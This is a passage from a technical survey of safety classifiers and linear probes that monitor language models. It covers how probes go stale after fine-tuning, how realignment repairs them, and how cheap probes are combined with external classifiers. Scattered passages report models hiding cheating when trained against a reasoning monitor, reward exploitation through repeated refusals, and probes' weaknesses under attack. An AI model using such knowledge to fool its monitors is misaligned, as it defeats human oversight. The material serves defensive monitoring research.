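Dingeto first tried the method on small models trained from scratch on stories with a fixed template. Freshly fitted probes recovered the chosen details, such as a character's name, perfectly in all five runs. The method raised the language-modeling loss by 0.001 nats per token. As expected, the heads decoded nothing about details that appeared only later in the story, since the hidden state couldn't yet contain them.

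The table shows results for Pythia-160M after 500 million tokens of further training. "Cost" is the increase in language-modeling loss over a model trained without heads. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. "Balanced" means that the presence loss gave rare words more weight.

| Target words | Presence loss | λ | Cost (nats) | AUROC of fresh presence probes |
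|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Plain | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 | Plain | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 | Plain | 0.03 | −0.003 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

Most rows come from a single run, so small differences in how much main-task performance drops mean little. With the plain loss, for example, the drop was larger at λ = 0.1 than at 0.3. The balanced result with 64 words is more reliable because it averages three runs. The 95% confidence interval for its drop is −0.015 to 0.034, so the drop may be zero. The drop with 512 words is too large to be noise. The model has only 768 features at each position, and the target words probably compete with the main task for them.

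Identity heads had a large effect even at a small λ, while presence heads did not. With the plain loss, presence heads added almost nothing at λ = 0.3. With identity heads at λ = 0.03, fresh probes could still identify the word eight tokens back with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 11.5% in the model trained without heads. The difference is probably that using the input can reduce the identity loss much more than the presence loss. If 64 words were equally common, guessing among them would give a loss of log 64, or 4.16 nats, and a good identity head could remove nearly all of it. For a word that appears in 1% of passages, a constant answer gives a loss of only 0.056 nats, so even a perfect presence head could reduce the loss by no more than that.

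### Why the head answered "absent"

With 512 target words, the plain presence loss caused the collapse described earlier, in which the heads always predicted "absent". To counter this, Dingeto weighted each word's positive examples by the inverse of the word's frequency, with weights capped at 100.

For a word that appears in 1% of passages, the weight is 100. The best constant output is then about 0.5, with a loss of 1.38, while a constant output of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.6. Reading its input can therefore reduce a head's loss by up to 1.38 from the best constant output, about 25 times the possible reduction under the plain loss. The maximum weight makes the correction weaker for rarer words. At a frequency of 0.1%, the best constant output is 0.09 and the largest possible reduction is about 0.34, still some 40 times that under the plain loss.

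Dingeto's rule is to choose targets for which a head can minimize its loss only by telling cases apart. For a harm classifier on ordinary traffic, that means giving harmful examples more weight or training on a set with many more of them, and then correcting the predicted probabilities.

Dingeto measured readability only with new probes, because a head and a backbone that train together could adapt to each other. The probes were fitted to part of the held-out text and tested on the rest. They also revealed the failure with 512 words, where the heads' falling loss had looked like success. The published AUROC therefore measures the information in the backbone, not the accuracy of the jointly trained heads. An operator who planned to use those heads would also have to test them.

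### What RECAP makes readable

RECAP helped only with the words it trained on. Dingeto used probes to check claims, some deliberately false, about which words a passage contained. On the next 64 most common words, the probes did no better with RECAP than without it (AUROC 0.66 against 0.70). If the same is true of harm labels, training a head to recognize weapons requests may not help it recognize fraud requests.

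The probes were a useful monitor for the chosen words. A second model wrote descriptions of Pythia's hidden states, and the probes ranked its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 with RECAP and 0.823 without it. Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing those most likely to pass a different automatic check. The probes still separated true claims from false ones with RECAP (0.952) but performed at about chance without it (0.508).

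A model doesn't necessarily use the information that heads can read from its hidden state. When Dingeto altered the hidden state directly, the model's behavior barely changed. A model could therefore represent information accurately for the heads while computing its output from other features.

The heads don't have to train at every step. The gains fade once training continues without them, but applying their loss at every tenth step of a later run kept the presence AUROC at 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.81 without it. These results all come from one small model, so the drawbacks could be quite different in a large one.

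### A collision-risk head in a driving model

In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) trained a risk head jointly with a much larger backbone. Their driving model has a billion parameters and takes two seconds of video from one forward camera. One head proposes six paths for the next 6.4 seconds, and another estimates collision risk.

The path head was already partly trained when the risk head joined it. The joint loss was

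L = L_path + 5 · L_risk

Each training step used one batch of videos with recorded paths and another with collision labels. The risk head learned from the collision labels and from the probabilities predicted by an older model built only to predict collisions. For the first 500 of 25,000 steps, a stop-gradient kept the risk head from changing the backbone.

Joint training did almost no harm to the paths. The average distance between the actual path and the closest of the six proposed paths fell from 1.225 m to 1.209 m during this stage, compared with 1.208 m after a run of the same length without the risk loss. A loss weight of 5 therefore isn't necessarily too high, though these are single runs.

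The 1.209 m measures only the main task. The published scores for the risk head come from a later version, which Goldshmidt and colleagues trained for another 6,000 steps on a frozen backbone. It matched or beat the older collision model on five of six tests and was slightly worse on the sixth. But its backbone was more than three times as large, so these scores can't show whether joint training helped the risk head.

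The two tasks may have conflicted little because the pretrained backbone already held much of the information the risk head needed. Before any joint training, Goldshmidt and colleagues froze the backbone and fitted a risk head to it. The head reached an average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) of 0.893.

### A safety head that learns from explanations

Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, did measure the safety head. Their 3-billion-parameter model, PerceptGuard, judges requests that combine text, images, audio and video. It is a separate guard for other systems, not a chat model with a classifier attached.

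PerceptGuard's backbone trains on safety labels and on writing explanations for its verdicts. At inference, a small head classifies from the last layer without generating text. Jiang and colleagues added the training losses one at a time. The table shows average F1 on 24 sets of requests and 8 sets of responses, and recall on their new benchmark of 11,024 attacks.

| Training losses | F1, requests | F1, responses | Recall, attacks |
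|---|---|---|---|
| Safety labels | 87.44% | 74.05% | 71.43% |
| + risk relations | 88.60% | 73.39% | 76.24% |
| + explanations | 89.01% | 72.56% | 82.18% |
| + type of attack | 88.98% | 74.83% | 86.06% |

Learning to write explanations raised the head's recall by about six percentage points on a benchmark that contains only attacks. Flagging more requests of any kind would also raise recall there, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because false alarms would lower F1 on ordinary requests, and that F1 rose slightly. However, F1 on responses fell until the last loss was added.

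The "risk relations" concern requests whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together. For these, the loss is

L = max(0, 0.2 + r_part − r_whole)

where r_part is the highest risk score of any part and r_whole is the score of the full request. A stop-gradient on r_part keeps training from satisfying this loss by lowering the scores of the parts. The relation isn't enough by itself. If the riskiest part scores 0.02, a score of 0.22 for the whole request brings the loss to zero, but it is still below the 0.5 needed to flag the request. The ordinary safety labels have to supply the rest.

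Jiang and colleagues also proved when an extra loss like the one for explanations helps the classifier. Let θ stand for all the trained weights, C for the classification loss, g for its gradient, d for the update without explanations, and a for the gradient of the explanation loss. They compared two possible steps from the same starting point:

θ₀ = θ − ηd

θ₁ = θ − η(d + λa)

If ⟨g, a⟩ is positive, the step with explanations leaves the classification loss lower whenever

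η < 2⟨g, a⟩ / (β‖a‖(‖d‖ + ‖d + λa‖))

where β limits how quickly the gradient of C can change. This adds a condition on the step size to the earlier rule about the sign of the inner product. In their one-weight example, C = θ²/2, θ starts at 1, and d, a, λ and β are all 1, so η has to be below 2/3. With η = 0.5, the step with explanations lands exactly on the minimum, while the other leaves a loss of 0.125. With η = 0.8, the step with explanations overshoots and leaves a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the other.

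The proposition covers a single step and assumes that the gradients agree. The gain in recall suggests that explanations helped in this case, but it doesn't prove that gradient agreement was the reason. The explanations were also about safety, whereas a chat model's main loss rewards predicting all kinds of text, so it may help a safety head much less.

### Classifier heads on chat models

Researchers who attach safety heads to chat models often avoid joint training. Xuan and colleagues' ShieldHead is a small network that reads a chat model's last layer at every token. They describe the chat model as a pretrained feature extractor, count only the head's parameters as trainable, and use a loss with no language-modeling term, which implies that the chat model is frozen.

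A frozen backbone can support a good classifier. With the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, ShieldHead reached an average F1 of 79.3% on prompts and 84.3% on responses. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it added only 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 milliseconds needed to generate each token. On that same model, a five-layer head scored 4.7 points higher than a one-layer head on prompts and 5.0 points higher on responses, so the features contained information that the one-layer head could not use.

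Elesedy and colleagues also froze the chat model, but let the classifier change the features it reads. Their method, LoRA-Guard, adds a small trainable correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)AB

The original weights W stay fixed. The correction is formed from A and B, two thin matrices with few parameters and inner dimension r, and α sets its size. The system switches the correction on to judge a text and off to chat, so the chat model's answers stay exactly the same. The classifier gets features suited to its own task, but the system has to process the text a second time to compute them. The corrections gave better results than training an output head alone.

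The version of LoRA-Guard built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an F1 of 0.88 on BeaverTails with about 10 million extra parameters. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, scored 0.68, but it had not been trained on BeaverTails, and its false alarm rate was only 3%, compared with 15% for LoRA-Guard. LoRA-Guard did poorly on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, so its high score on BeaverTails partly reflects its training on that dataset.

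*Speculative Probing* (2026) comes closer to joint training. Some language models have an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead, which speeds up text generation. In models such as Qwen3.5, this module trains together with the backbone throughout pretraining. The method later freezes the module and uses its features for tasks such as detecting unsafe prompts, training only 16,000 to 20,000 parameters per task. The joint training therefore covers only text prediction, and the safety labels never change the backbone.

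The safety loss leaves the chat model unchanged in all of these designs, so none of them can show how a safety head degrades under joint training.

### When a score carries hidden information

A different problem arises when the main task uses the safety score. Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, are a simple case. They predict a few named concepts from the input and then compute their final answer from those concepts alone. In sequential training, the developer trains the concept predictor first and freezes it before training the part that gives the answer. In joint training, both parts minimize

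L = L_answer + λ · L_concept

The answer's loss can then change the meaning of the concept scores, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the concept is "this request is about chemicals", the final answer is whether to refuse, and half of all chemical requests are dangerous. A perfect concept predictor outputs 1 for every chemical request. The final part of the model therefore receives the same score for dangerous and harmless chemical requests, and the best it can do is give each a 50% probability of refusal, for a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

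Joint training can lower the total loss by teaching the model to output 0.99 for harmless chemical requests and 0.90 for dangerous ones. This raises the average concept loss by only 0.058, and the final part of the model can learn to separate the two values almost perfectly, so the total loss falls for any λ below about 12. Raising λ further shrinks the reduction for a given pair of outputs but doesn't rule out the strategy. Outputs of 0.999 and 0.990 raise the concept loss by only 0.0055, so the total loss still falls for λ up to about 125, as long as the final part can detect the smaller gap.

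The concept predictor's score no longer gives the probability that a request is about chemicals, because training has made its exact value also carry information about danger. Most measures don't detect this, since every chemical request still scores well above 0.5 and AUROC can stay at 1. Calibration reveals part of the problem, because requests that are certainly about chemicals score 0.90 instead of 1. Sequential training removes the incentive to encode danger in the score. Some leakage is still possible when the concept predictor is uncertain, because its uncertainty may itself be related to whether the request is dangerous.

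Goldshmidt and colleagues' driving model has a similar connection. A small module chooses among the six paths, using the risk head's score as one of its inputs. They froze the backbone and all the other heads before training this module, so it could not change what the score meant. The module still raised the model's pass rate on a benchmark of real collisions and near-misses from 20.2% to 39.3%.

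RECAP's heads don't feed into the model's output, so the main task has no such reason to hide information in them.

### Refusal heads and reinforcement learning

Very little direct evidence exists on refusal heads trained jointly with a chat model through reinforcement learning. A refusal head predicts whether the assistant will, or should, refuse a request. RECAP used ordinary text and word labels, PerceptGuard doesn't hold conversations, and the driving model learned its paths from recorded drives. The results for value heads and confidence reports come from reinforcement learning, but both get new labels from every graded answer. A refusal head may need people or another model to label each new batch.

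Whether those labels go out of date depends on what the head predicts. Labels for whether the assistant should refuse stay valid until the operator's policy changes, but labels for what the assistant will do change with its behavior. Suppose the assistant refuses 40% of borderline requests at the start of training and 10% at the end. A head trained only on the early behavior would predict four times as many refusals as occur at the end, even if the features had not changed.

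Penalizing the assistant when the head gives its answer a high harm score creates a further risk, because training then favors anything that lowers the score, including harmful answers that the head fails to recognize. The head's own loss can counter this only if its training data include labeled examples of those new answers. Dingeto cites earlier work in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning led the model to hide its cheating instead of becoming honest. RECAP avoids that incentive because its heads learn from facts about the text, and the model is not rewarded for making a harmful text look harmless.

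## Safety classifiers left unchanged while the model is trained further

Developers often train a safety classifier once and keep using it after training the model further. The classifier's weights stay the same, but the model features it takes as input change. How much accuracy the classifier loses depends on how much those features change along the directions it uses.

### Rotation, shift and stretch

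A linear head with weights w gives each hidden state the score w·h, so it reads only one direction in the features. Suppose w has length 1, and harmful and harmless requests form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centers of the clouds are 3 apart, and w points straight from the harmless center to the harmful one. If further training rotates the line between the centers by an angle θ, the average scores of the two classes differ by only

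d′ = 3 cos θ

The spread of the scores stays at 1, so the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean d′ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses this rule to predict how much performance a reused probe should lose.

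| Rotation | AUROC, old head | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, old head | AUROC, refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 35° | 0.96 | 55% | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.86 | 20% | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1% | 0.98 |

The refitted head rotates with the features, so it performs equally well at every angle. Beyond 90°, the old head ranks harmful requests below harmless ones, and at 120° its AUROC is 0.14.

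If training instead adds the same vector to every hidden state, every score changes by the same amount and AUROC stays at 0.98. But a threshold originally set for a 1% false-positive rate no longer works as intended. If all scores fall by 1, it catches 37% of harmful requests instead of 75%. If they rise by 1, it flags 9% of harmless requests. A shift like this could explain why the old thresholds in Cao and colleagues' experiments missed so many harmful requests while AUROC stayed high.

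An operator can correct the false-positive rate using only harmless requests, by moving the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. But the requests have to resemble the classifier's real traffic. Alpman and Altun (2026) found in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that a threshold set on harmless prompts from one dataset gave too many false alarms on another.

Training can also increase the variance of some features. Suppose the head puts a small weight of 0.1 on a second feature that is unrelated to harm. With a standard deviation of 1, that feature adds almost no noise to the score. If training raises its standard deviation to 10, it adds as much noise as the useful feature does, and AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.93. A refitted head would set that weight to zero.

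Real features don't form round clouds, and the angle alone is a poor guide to how much separation an old probe keeps. *Linear Probes Transfer* tested four models distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning, in which the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 31° to 35°. By the cosine rule, the old probes should have kept 82–86% of the separation between the classes, but they kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes ignore.

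The old thresholds worked less well on the distilled models. On benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes raised false alarms 29–42% of the time on the original models and 38–68% of the time on the distilled ones, although AUROC on that test set never fell by more than 0.015.

### Duan's test of routine updates

Duan tested how often ordinary updates to a model make a probe stale. For Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), Duan fitted linear probes that read the last token of the prompt, covering four tasks, six layers and five different subsamples of the training data. Duan then kept the probes fixed while the models went through twelve kinds of update.

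Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources. The others used LoRA, the small trainable correction to the weights that LoRA-Guard also uses. Duan trained one correction for general instructions, one for refusals and one for removing personal information, and tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update was QLoRA, which trains the correction on top of a quantized model. Three of the quantized versions were not publicly available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cases.

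| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
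| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

According to Duan, the results split because quantization is meant to preserve the model's behavior, while fine-tuning can change its features. Merging had no effect, as expected, because the merged model computes nearly the same function.

QLoRA's worse figures aren't directly comparable with LoRA's, because Duan trained the QLoRA correction only on safety data, whereas the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained both on refusals and found no consistent difference between them.

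The 2,520 cases also amount to far fewer independent tests, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cases come from four trained corrections on each of two models. Duan did repeat the safety correction with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

### Which classifiers went stale

The next table averages over all the updates, including the nearly harmless quantized ones.

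| What the probe detects | Original AUROC | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

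Privacy probes did worst. At least 82% of the fine-tuned privacy cases must have had a large drop, because only 16 quantized cases of any kind had one. Duan suggests that signs of personal information are fine details of the text, and that a model may store them in features that vary little and are easily displaced by training. Some of the updates also directly trained the models to handle personal information differently.

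The refusal probes started with a nearly perfect AUROC, and in that range AUROC barely falls even when the classes get noticeably closer. Converting the medians to d′ with the formula above corrects for this. In d′, the refusal probes lost about 8% of their separation and the privacy probes about 31%, so the privacy probes did degrade more. Despite their name, the refusal probes predict whether a request is unsafe, not what the model will do, so their labels stay valid after further training.

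Even so, refusal probes aren't always stable. Bakker and Louizos fitted probes to the same set of prompts and then trained two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Average AUROC fell by 8 to 10 percentage points on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 5 to 8 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. It's unclear why these results differ from Duan's, but developers can't assume that a refusal probe will work as well after safety training.

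Bakker and Louizos also tried a probe that depends less on the model's coordinates. It represents each text by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example texts, using six layers at once. AUROC fell by only 3 to 4 points on the smaller model and by about 1 point or less on the larger one. A version that used one layer at a time did worse than an ordinary probe on the larger model, so combining layers may account for much of the benefit.

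Classifiers that judge responses may degrade faster than those that judge prompts. In a check of 12 cases, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's responses and by 0.030 for probes on the prompts.

Testing every classifier after every update takes time, so Duan trained a model to predict which ones would fail, using only information available before the update. Checking the 30% of cases the model ranked riskiest caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than checking the same share ranked by simpler methods. The predictions can help decide which classifiers to test first, but they don't replace testing.

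### Repair without labels

If the information has only moved, a developer can move it back. The method needs no labels:

1. Run the same unlabeled texts through the old model and the new one, and save both sets of hidden states.
2. Fit a map that turns each new hidden state h′ into something close to the old one, h. With a linear map plus a shift, this can mean choosing A and b to minimize Σ‖Ah′ + b − h‖².
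3. Give the mapped hidden states to the old classifier.

The old classifier already contains what the labels taught it, so the map only has to restore the input it expects. For a linear head the map adds no computation at run time, because

w·(Ah′ + b) = (Aᵀw)·h′ + w·b

The developer can store Aᵀw as the new weights and w·b as a constant. To fit the map, the developer needs the old model or its saved activations.

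Duan tested realignment on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that were stale enough to need it. A case counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, a lenient criterion that the results far exceeded. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harm probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models' activations correctly.

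These results come from two fairly small models and light fine-tuning that restricted the trained corrections to a few directions. They are also reported as AUROC, so an operator would still have to reset the threshold and check recall.

The drift was much faster in Dingeto's small models, where fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps with all three random seeds. A linear map plus a shift restored them, and fitting it took about 7,000 pairs of activations. The same kind of map also worked for six pairs of models trained from different seeds, whose features had never matched.

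Dingeto then restricted the map to find out what kind of movement it was undoing. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. To recover nearly all of it, the map also had to stretch the features, in 16 to 64 directions. Only one of the three pairs in this analysis was a model and its own later version, so the split between rotation and stretching could differ in other cases.

However, more flexible maps aren't always better. Alpman and Altun moved probes between six language models from four families, fitting each map on 600 unlabeled sentences. Flexible maps matched the activations on those sentences more closely than rotations did, but the probes then worked less well, even when the maps were fitted on 20,000 sentences. The flexible maps shrank some directions much more than others, which distorted the directions the probes needed. A developer should therefore choose a map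 by how well the classifier then performs on at least a small labeled test set, rather than by how closely the activations match.

How the original probe is fitted also affects how well it transfers. The simplest probe uses the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Alpman and Altun found that it usually transferred better than logistic regression, which often gives weight to features that vary little. Those weights help on the original model but can add noise on another, as in the stretching example. On a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.97 after transfer, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. On a test of truthfulness, using the simple probe instead of logistic regression lowered AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but slightly raised it after transfer.

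Realignment can't update a label that depends on the model's behavior. One of Alpman and Altun's probes predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Its AUROC was 0.82 when they trained it on the target model and 0.62 when they transferred it from another model. The models often disagreed about which prompts would make them give in, so even perfect realignment would have left the probe predicting the source model's behavior instead of the target's. The same limit applies to an assistant's error predictor, because its labels depend on which answers the assistant gets wrong.

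### After reinforcement learning

None of Duan's updates used reinforcement learning, and there is little direct evidence on how safety probes perform after a long run of it. *Linear Probes Transfer* includes a preliminary check of models that had learned math by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to those of the original models, and the old harm probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. This shows that reinforcement learning can leave features nearly unchanged, but not whether a probe would still work after a run that changed them.

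Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their probe predicted which task a prompt had paired with a given name, so it was not a safety classifier. The accuracy of a probe left unchanged during training fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, compared with the 98% that Duan's retrained probes recovered after light fine-tuning.

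The other half may be partly noise rather than lost information, because another refitted probe on the same training run showed no clear trend.

The layer a classifier reads probably matters as well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a fixed list. The overlap between the features active before and after training fell steadily from 1 to 0.716. The largest drift in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 but 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. This suggests a head on a late layer needs checking sooner, although in Duan's experiments QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers.

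### When refitting fails

Neither realignment nor refitting helps once the model has lost the information, as happened after Dingeto removed RECAP's heads. New probes identified the word eight tokens back with 99% accuracy at first, 32% after 250 steps of training on text prediction alone, and 17% after 2,000 steps. That last figure is close to the 14% for a model that had never had the heads.

The new training text was not the cause, because the same loss occurred when Dingeto used fresh text from the original source. Words that the heads had never covered stayed as readable as before. Training therefore removed mainly what the heads had added. (Feature collapse in a classifier's backbone is a similar loss.)

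Refitted harm probes usually recover, perhaps because a chat model that learns to refuse harmful requests uses information about harm to do so. If a classifier detects something the main task never uses, further training may lose the information it needs, because the main task does nothing to preserve it.

### When the score becomes a training target

None of these experiments used the fixed probe's score in the further training, so any damage was a side effect. If the score is part of the training objective, training directly favors changes to the probe's inputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a fixed probe then becomes unreliable, because its score can improve while the unwanted behavior continues. A probe refitted repeatedly to the current model stayed informative, and the behavior also improved. Probes newly fitted after training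 detected their target property about as well as probes on the original model.

Another approach is to compute the reward from a frozen copy of the model, so that training can't change the features used to compute the score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that this preserved monitoring better than training through the probe directly. A Llama model's activations stayed within 3% of their original size, though a Mistral model still became harder to monitor in its last layers. The model could still exploit the reward by changing the text it generated. With extended training, answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but weren't useful.

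## Separately trained monitors compared with shared ones

A monitor can be "separate" in having its own training, its own network, or both. A head trained jointly with the main task has neither. Developers fit most production probes to a finished model, so these probes have their own training but not their own network. An external classifier has both. Because a probe reads the model's features, it can become less accurate when the model changes. A monitor with its own network avoids this problem but takes more compute to run.

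Much of the benefit of a separate monitor comes from training it separately, even if it uses the main model's features. If a monitor's loss never reaches the main model, the monitor can't harm the main task, and a developer can replace it without retraining anything else. This is true of both probes and external classifiers. A monitor with its own network is also protected from changes in the main model's features, but it can't use those features, which may be better than those of any monitor the developer can afford to run.

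### One retrained layer against a whole classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared separate and shared monitors, training every classifier on the same set of roughly 70,000 prompts. They built standalone classifiers from smaller models in the main model's family, which needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of its compute. They also retrained only the last layer of the largest model, and fitted linear probes to its activations.

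About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts came from a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, rewritten using some methods that the training data did not include. Another 2,500 came from people who had obtained a harmful response while trying to break earlier safeguards. Many of the harmless prompts merely sounded dangerous, so false alarms were more common than they would be in ordinary traffic.

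The score was the paper's variant of AUROC for low false-positive rates, which measures the area under a plot of recall against the logarithm of the false-positive rate. On this scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

| Classifier sharing the main model's features | Extra compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% standalone classifier |
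| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% standalone classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% standalone classifiers |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% standalone classifier |

The figures for the retrained layer and for the two cheapest probes are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential.

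The two probes that use the least compute differ only in how they combine token scores. If a harmful passage of 10 neighboring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt scores 1 on every token and the rest of the prompt scores 0, the plain average is only 0.01. The other probe keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average. Its output is the highest value that average reaches, which here is 0.999.

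The retrained layer seems to have benefited from the larger model's features. On data like the training set, it had a much higher loss than standalone classifiers with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues infer that features from a larger model generalize better to unfamiliar prompts.

They also retrained the whole of the largest model as a classifier, and it did slightly better than the version with one retrained layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. Separate weights therefore had a small advantage at equal size, but sharing had a large advantage when compute was limited.

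None of these classifiers was trained jointly with the main model, so the experiment doesn't show the size of the side effects that Cunningham and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The test prompts came from people who were attacking other models and didn't know about these detection methods, so nobody attacked these classifiers directly. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse relative to standalone classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are part of the model being attacked. The standalone classifiers could also improve with longer training or by learning from a larger model's outputs.

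### Combining a probe with an external classifier

A developer can use a cheap monitor to decide which requests deserve an expensive one. If the first costs C₁, the second costs C₂, and a fraction f of harmless traffic reaches the second, the total cost is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and a full-size classifier checks only 5% of requests, together they use 5.1% of the main model's compute, instead of the 100% needed to run the classifier on every request. Cunningham and colleagues found that such pairs could cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some pairs did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, apparently because the two stages made different errors and the first removed some of the second's false alarms.

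*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested such combinations more thoroughly. Its probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The two external classifiers are a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5 and one built from an internal model about a third of that size. All three classify the response together with the prompt, and the researchers set each to refuse 0.1% of a set of real conversations. The researchers then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain dangerous information. No exchanges from these people were in the training data.

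The probe did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the Haiku one. It failed to stop about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two external classifiers did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the probe and the external classifier each catch things the other cannot. The difference in rankings supports this but doesn't show which kinds of request each one misses. The researchers chose the best mixture on the test set, which somewhat favors the combinations,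 though equal weights did nearly as well.

A simple model shows why the correlation matters. Suppose two monitors each catch 50% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. Averaging keeps the distance between the harmful and harmless means, but multiplies the variance within each class by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the monitors' scores in that class. At the same false-positive rate, the average then catches:

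- 52% of harmful requests if ρ = 0.9
- 64% if ρ = 0.5
- 83% if ρ = 0

The production system uses a probe to screen all traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the external classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A serious breach is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

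| System | Relative compute | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic, according to Anthropic, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first published system. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is also far below the first system's 0.38%, but slightly above the rates of the two designs in the middle of the table.

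The evidence that the probe made the system harder to break is weaker. The lowest breach rate comes from one success in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for two external classifiers, that many attempts would produce 1.7 successes on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models. These tests support the claim that adding a probe cut the compute needed for monitoring about eightfold without an obvious loss of protection, but they can't establish that protection improved.

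### Trained probes against prompted language models

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 training examples. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They compared the probes with external monitors, which were Gemini models given written instructions to judge each request but no special training.

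The weighted error in the last column counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. "Jailbreaks" are prompts that use published ways to get around safeguards, and "disguised" attacks are new ones written by a language model.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, jailbreaks | Missed, disguised | Weighted error |
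|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
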